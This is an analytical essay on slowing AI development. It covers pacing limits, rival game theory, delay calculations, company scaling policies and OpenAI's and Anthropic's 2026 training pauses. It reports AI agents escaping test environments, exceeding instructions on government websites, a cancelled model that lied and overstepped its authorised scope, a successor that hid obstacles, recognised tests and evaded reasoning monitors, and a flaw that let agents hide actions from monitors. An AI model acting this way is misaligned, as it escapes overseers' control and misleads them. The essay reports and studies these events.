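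Pacing also needs a measure of capability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause but complains that nobody knows what it means in practice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, offer a partial answer in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

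As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports, they suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It uses the same penalty as pretraining:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{average of } -\log p},$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that did come next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. At one quarter, its perplexity is 4, so lower is better. Regulators could calculate this on a fixed text, although they would have to adjust for the different ways in which companies split text into tokens. But further training and better tools can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone would miss that.

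Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism seems right until somebody names a threshold. Altman and Brockman do say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The UK AI Security Institute has found that monitoring is already getting harder, so a serious version of this test could soon start to restrict companies.

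### Would a rival wait too?

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) disputes the common assumption that competitors will race whatever the others do. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently, gives the example of a country that expects a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

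To see what follows, suppose the first country values a future it leads at 1, one its rival leads at 0.5, a shared one at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values for the first country are then:

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First country waits | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| First country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The best choice is to do whatever the rival does. If both countries see the situation this way and each trusts the other to keep an agreement to wait, neither has a reason to break it. But a country that puts the risk at 1% in every case would value rushing alone at 0.99 and waiting together at about 0.74, so it would rush whatever its rival did. Persuading a rival that the danger is real may therefore matter as much as inspecting its data centres.

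Even a successful agreement may not last long. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. This progress would probably slow during a pause, but an agreement that limits only chips would still have to get stricter over time. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold for a few years but doubts it could hold for decades.

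Restraint could also do harm by giving one government or coalition control of the most powerful AI, or by letting authoritarian states catch up. If countries had to approve each other's models, they might have to share the secrets that rivals want most. Carlsmith still wants governments to work now on the ability to restrain AI, before they are sure they need it. *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose that ability, warns that chips may spread, algorithms may improve and someone may release a catastrophically dangerous model.

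### Building defences instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that safety depends mainly on holding models back. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This would give people time to adapt. They would put defences in the systems that attackers target. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can check the sender and the links. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

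But slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't slow attackers. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of companies that hadn't adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that defenders can use AI too, and that Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first was the kind of measure they favour.

How well this works depends on how quickly defenders can respond. A company can repair software within days, but manufacturing a new vaccine for everyone takes months. Even for software, defenders have limited time, because open-weight models match the hacking skills of closed ones within months. Slower progress at the frontier would give defenders longer, so pacing can support better defences. Unlike pacing, defences also work against models whose developers refuse to slow down.

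### What delay could cost

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and slow ageing, a year's delay might lead to some 60 million more deaths. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, where waiting for a better surgeon is also dangerous.

In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it carries a probability $x$ of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

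$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This doesn't mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation compares launching now only with never launching, counts every extra year of life equally and ignores people who are not yet born. Bostrom's later models relax some of these assumptions and often recommend waiting.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that most people would never accept such a gamble, and that Bostrom doesn't ask whether they consent to it. Häggström also cares about future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. Bostrom leaves them out to isolate one moral consideration, but any government using the calculation would have to include them.

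The forum writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would mean losing the benefits of AI altogether. On this view, AI progress depends on a rush of investment, and investors who were scared off might not return. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it very unlikely that people would give up such a valuable technology for good. She compares the worry to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put you out, in case you can never get warm again. Grace's reply seems stronger against a permanent loss than against a long investment slump, which is easier to imagine. Even after a slump, though, the chips, the models and the knowledge would mostly still be there.

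### When is another year worth waiting for?

These arguments fit into one inequality. Another year's delay is worthwhile if

$$\text{risk removed by waiting} > \text{benefits lost} + \text{risk added by less careful rivals}.$$

Let $R$ be the risk of catastrophe from going ahead now, and $s$ the share of that risk which a year of safety work removes. Let $d$ be the chance that a person alive today dies during the year and so misses the benefits, and $r$ the extra risk from rivals who gain ground in the meantime. Ignoring some small terms, the inequality becomes

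$$sR > d(1-R) + r.$$

The factor $1-R$ is there because people who die during the delay lose out only if the launch would have gone well.

Carlsmith puts $d$ at about 0.75%. If $R$ is 20% and a year's work removes 30% of it, waiting a year lowers the risk by 6 percentage points. The delay also loses 0.6 points in benefits and lets rivals add, say, 1 point of risk, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Each further year's work removes less risk because less remains, and eventually it is better to go ahead.

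The table repeats the calculation for four levels of difficulty. The comparisons come from a scale by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, but the risks and rates of progress are invented. The last two columns show the delay that gives a person alive today the best chance of living to see a good outcome.

| If alignment is like | Risk now | Share removed per year | Best delay if rivals add 1 point a year | Best delay if everyone waits |
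|---|---|---|---|---|
| An easy engineering problem | 2% | 50% | None | 1 year |
| Making steam engines safe | 20% | 30% | 4 years | 6 years |
| The Apollo programme | 60% | 5% | 15 years | 30 years |
| Proving whether P equals NP | 90% | 0.5% | None | About 80 years |

In the first and last rows, delay is not worthwhile if rivals carry on. In the easy case, there is little risk left to remove. In the hardest case, a year's work removes less than half a point of risk, and the rivals add more than that. Going ahead would still have a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the sensible response is to make the rivals stop, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares insist on a global ban. The formula also assumes steady progress. If a breakthrough were likely after ten years, waiting ten years could be worthwhile even though waiting one was not.

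In the simplest version of Bostrom's timing model, with a starting risk of 50%, launching at once is best if safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year. The best delay is 9.4 years if it removes 10%, 3.9 years if it removes 50%, and about a year if it removes 99%.

The best length of delay also depends on moral views, especially if rivals wait too. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would replace the 0.75% with the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith puts at roughly 0.1%. In the steam-engine case, the best delay then doubles from 6 to 12 years if everyone waits, but rises only from 4 to 5 if they don't. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds that other dangers could count against delay, since a safe superintelligence might reduce them. Delay tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is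 high compared with those other dangers.

Some apparent disagreements about how hard the safety problems are may be about how much risk to accept. If two years of work could halve the risk, as Amodei's hopes for a year or two might suggest, a 20% risk would fall to 10% in that time. At that rate, getting it below 1% would take almost nine years. Amodei and Lifland could therefore agree about the speed of research and still disagree about whether a short slowdown is enough.

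Nobody has a reliable estimate of $R$ or $s$. A government could still learn something about $s$ during a slowdown by checking whether serious surprises became rarer as researchers looked harder for them. Reviewing the decision regularly, with the option to extend or end the delay, would make better use of this evidence than a fixed six-month pause.

### Can AI do the safety research?

If AI systems could do much of the research, $s$ might rise sharply. Carlsmith considers automating research the most important use of any time gained, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to enhance human intelligence first, but Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade. Enhanced humans could also seek power.

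The best evidence in favour is an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude agents beat experienced researchers at reducing failures that had public benchmarks. But much safety research starts earlier, with deciding which problem is worth studying and whether an experiment would reveal anything.

That kind of judgement is harder to train, because it may take years to find out which of two research proposals was better. As a result, more capable models may not acquire it automatically.

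Small differences in judgement compound over a long project. Suppose a project involves five independent choices between a better and a worse direction. A researcher who is right 80% of the time will get all five right in 33% of cases, while a model that is right 60% of the time will do so in only 8%.

People could make these choices and leave the experiments to AI. That would still help, but it would limit the speed of the research. If agents produced 1,000 proposals a week and an expert needed half an hour to assess each, one expert would need more than 12 working weeks to assess a week's proposals. People would also have to check the agents' work for sabotage, since a misaligned model could do well on every public benchmark while steering the research away from its own faults.

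Automation can also speed up capability research, which usually has clearer scores to aim for. Suppose AI makes both kinds of research three times faster. Each new model would then arrive after the same amount of safety research as before, but in a third of the time, and people would have only a third as long to check that research. A slowdown would still be needed, and automated safety research would make it more valuable because each month gained would allow more work.

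## Can developers hold a model back long enough to fix it?

Developers can hold a model back for weeks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026. That was long enough to repair security flaws that engineers could find, and to replace one badly behaved model with a somewhat better one. No developer has yet held a model back for as long as it might take to remove deception or unauthorised actions altogether. Anthropic, which made the best-known promise to pause, has since made that promise depend on what its rivals do.

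### What the companies promised

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time it increased effective computing power fourfold. It also promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready, except in extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened an imminent catastrophe.

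Anthropic loosened this promise in stages. In October 2024, it added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival without comparable safeguards was about to cross a dangerous threshold, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In May 2025, it made a fairly small change to its third level of safeguards, narrowing the requirement that it guard against theft by its own staff. It did this about a week before it released the first model that needed that level.

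In 2023, a pause under Anthropic's policy depended on the state of the company's own safeguards. Under the 2026 version, a delay also depends on Anthropic's lead and its rivals' precautions. The company therefore makes no firm promise to stop in a close race against careless rivals, which is when safeguards are most likely to fall behind. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but outsiders can't check what the company believes the way they can check a test result.

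Other companies have made similar promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds. OpenAI also decides for itself which safeguards will meet its promise to protect a Critical model during development. An internal safety group recommends them, and the company's leaders can reject its advice, though a board committee oversees their decisions.

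### What stopped in 2026

On August 7, OpenAI announced it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. This is the clearest case of a company slowing down because a model had approached a threshold in the company's own policy. OpenAI's other pauses in training followed incidents, and Anthropic said no incident had prompted its delay.

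| Company and date | What it held back | What carried on | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Customer products and some research | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest reinforcement learning run and some work on Astra | Smaller training runs and tests | The largest run was still on hold on August 18 |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most advanced models | ChatGPT and the service for developers | Until October 1 |
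| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of earlier models | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Anthropic, November | Its next pretraining run | Other research and development | Until at least January |

The first of these pauses followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. The September pause followed a less serious escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), dates that escape to September 20 and the announcement of the pause to September 25, so training stopped for between 6 and 11 days.

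By then, OpenAI was also reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed this review. OpenAI expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged.

The two escapes suggest that the summer's work improved detection more than prevention. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, the agent that started the Hugging Face attack had left its test environment without OpenAI's knowledge. 北京商报 reported that in the September escape, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. But the model still got out, even though OpenAI had described its new network controls about a month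 earlier and its reward system already penalised such escapes. OpenAI abandoned the training run and said it would start a new one with more alignment measures.

Before resuming frontier AI training on October 1, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so the exercise made other people's software safer too. OpenAI also barred its training systems from the internet.

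This is the kind of problem that a short pause can fix. An engineer can find a gap in a network, close it and test whether it stays closed. But outsiders have had less chance to check the results. During a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported in late October that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

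OpenAI's caution did burden the company. In August, it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That month, its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Yet it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. Only a limited group of testers could use the model's full hacking abilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). This let OpenAI shorten the delay, because only the public version had to be safe enough for everyone.

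### The model OpenAI cancelled and the one it released

GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest thing to an experiment on whether a developer can hold a model back and fix it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without help. The company cancelled the launch in late September.

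*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026).

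Suppose an agent has to update a report but lacks permission to open one of the files. It could ask the user, leave out the missing figures, or try to bypass the restriction. Rewarding it only for finished reports encourages it to bypass the restriction. Penalising it heavily for unauthorised actions may encourage it to leave out the figures instead. If it also hides the omission, the developer has replaced an unauthorised action with a misleading report.

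OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it reported that both new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. They scored about the same on most alignment tests, but on two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, but this works only where a developer adds the instructions.

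| | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
| Staying within its authority | Worse | Better in simulated workplace tasks |
| Reporting honestly | Worse | Worse at mentioning obstacles on two tests |
| Other alignment tests | Not part of the stated reason for cancelling | Mostly about the same |
| Outcome | Cancelled | Released |

The rows may report results from different tests. Press accounts of GPT-6.1 give only the subjects of the two tests it failed, and the published comparison for GPT-6.2 uses GPT-6 as its baseline. These sources therefore don't establish that GPT-6.2 would pass the tests GPT-6.1 failed. They also don't show whether OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1 or trained its replacement differently from an earlier stage, which matters for judging whether the delay itself helped.

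GPT-6.2 showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). Some of the fall in improper actions could therefore come from the model recognising the tests. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

OpenAI appears to have kept a model whose behaviour had got worse away from the public and, within two months, sold one that behaved roughly as well as GPT-6. This is a success for testing before release, but it is much weaker evidence that a delay can make a model better behaved than the one already on sale. Cancelling a release also doesn't protect anyone from what a model does inside the company, where several of the year's worst incidents began.

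### How much time a delay gains

Anthropic put off its next pretraining run until at least January to work on safety and security. It also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The wait is meant as a small first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own more capable successors.

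The AI Futures Project has estimated how long such measures would delay two milestones, an AI that fully automates AI research and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The figures below are Lifland's medians, except for the last row, which is a rough estimate by Larsen and Dean.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| A pretraining run starts six weeks late, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
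| A 14-day wait | About 2 weeks for AI research and 4 weeks for white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |
| A 15% limit on the share of computing power used to improve capabilities | About a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

In their figures for the waits, the forecasters assumed that companies would keep waiting the whole time AI is taking over AI research. For the 60- to 90-day version, they also assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which they call generous. They stress that their forecasts span a wide range, and they think their model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

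A six-week delay can gain so little because research doesn't stop. As a much simpler calculation than theirs, suppose that having the new model would make research 6% faster. In 42 days without it, researchers make as much progress as they would have made with it in

$$\frac{42}{1.06} \approx 39.6 \text{ days},$$

so the delay sets them back about 2.4 days. If the new model would instead have doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set them back 21 days. Pauses of this kind should therefore gain more time as AI does more of the research, provided that the researchers really do go without the new model.

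The forecasts show a larger gain from the 14-day wait partly because companies would repeat it with each new model. But Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment, and its rivals don't have to do the same. If another company reached the milestone first, Anthropic's wait would delay the first dangerous system by less than forecast.

Two or three extra days would barely help society prepare, but delaying a run can have other benefits. If Anthropic's engineers spend the six weeks closing security holes, the next model will be trained in a more secure environment, regardless of when AI research is automated. How much that helps depends on whether the remaining problems are like a badly configured network, which engineers can fix in weeks, or like a model that has learned to produce whatever its grader scores highly, which nobody knows how to fix on a schedule.

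### What it costs to fall behind

Both companies have acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors when they slow down. Even open-weight models are only months behind in hacking skills, so a leader doesn't have years to spare. If a company with a five-month lead stopped all its research for three six-week pauses, it would use up most of that lead.

Anthropic's delay sacrifices far less than that, for the same reason that it gains so little time. If postponing one run takes only two or three days off a company's lead, the company can take many such measures and stay ahead. But a pause long enough to matter uses up the lead that was supposed to make the pause possible.

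China makes this harder, because an American company that wants Washington to slow everyone down has to persuade officials who see AI as a race. In September, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters the same week that the US was not "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead, as Condon reported. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and wants to keep controls on chip exports while seeking cooperation on safety. Since the September agreement, the US and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. Either government could use it to warn the other about an escaped model, but not to verify that the other has slowed its training.

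Investors add pressure even if they never ask a company to take risks. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2 listed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A developer has to pay for the chips it has promised to rent even if it trains no new model on them. It can use some of them to serve customers, as OpenAI did during its pauses, but a long halt would eventually leave it selling an older model than its rivals sell while paying for the same chips.

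### Why companies can't simply agree to wait

The leading companies could respond to competition by all pausing together, but this is risky under American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to hold back new products could look like one. A company that pauses on its own doesn't face this antitrust risk.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

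The US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it easier for companies to share information about a dangerous flaw, but it would probably reassure them less about agreeing on how quickly to train new models. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid much of the difficulty, since companies wouldn't need to agree with each other.

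### How anyone could check

A company's promise to slow down does little to reassure a rival that can't tell whether the company has kept it. An outsider who knew only that OpenAI's data centres were busy in August could not have told whether its pause was real.

Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly publish how they use their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures. The company would log every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it, which chips it used and how long it ran. It would then sort the jobs by purpose, using AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals.

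In one example, a company starts by spending 64% of its computing power on improving capabilities and 19% on serving customers. After slowing down, it spends 19% on capabilities and 51% on customers. The company keeps using its chips and earns money from most of them, so this is easier to accept than switching them off. A rival could also see the change without learning the details of any experiment.

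Classifying jobs as safety or capabilities research would cause arguments. For example, training a model to notice its own mistakes could make it more honest, but also better at programming. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. That would stop developers from getting around a strict limit by labeling capabilities work as safety research, but some useful safety research would then have to compete with product development for the same computing power.

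An auditor also has to find computing power that a company leaves out of its records. This is hard even with a cooperative American company, and harder with a secret project in another country. Audited records could still help American companies learn to trust each other's figures before governments try to reach an agreement with China. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year gained by a 15% limit to set up something more lasting.

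### Who benefits from talk of slowing down?

A sceptic would say that the leading companies talk about slowing down because it benefits them. Calling a product too dangerous to release advertises how powerful it is, and a limit on everyone's progress would protect whoever was ahead when it began. When OpenAI paused training in September, experts told BFM.ru (*OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*, 2026) that they doubted it was willing to give its competitors time and suspected the announcement was partly publicity.

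Past cases partly support them. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of the danger of misuse, then released it nine months later. In 2026, OpenAI kept its customer products running throughout its pauses in training. Anthropic was among the leading developers when it announced its delay, and outsiders can't tell whether the postponed training run would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

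But the publicity explanation fits some decisions better than others. OpenAI had to tell the public that its next model was more deceptive than the last one, and it gave up a launch planned for the following month. According to Reuters, it has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which is unlikely to attract customers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after its own incidents, 北京商报 reported. These choices had real disadvantages for the companies, even if the companies also hoped to gain from looking responsible.

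A pause can be useful even if the company's motives are mixed, since a network flaw fixed for publicity is still fixed. But motives matter when safety and self-interest conflict, for example when a leader loses its lead or a pause would have to last a year. The companies haven't yet had to choose between them. If Anthropic published audited records of its computing use from before and during its delay, people could at least see how much it had slowed down.
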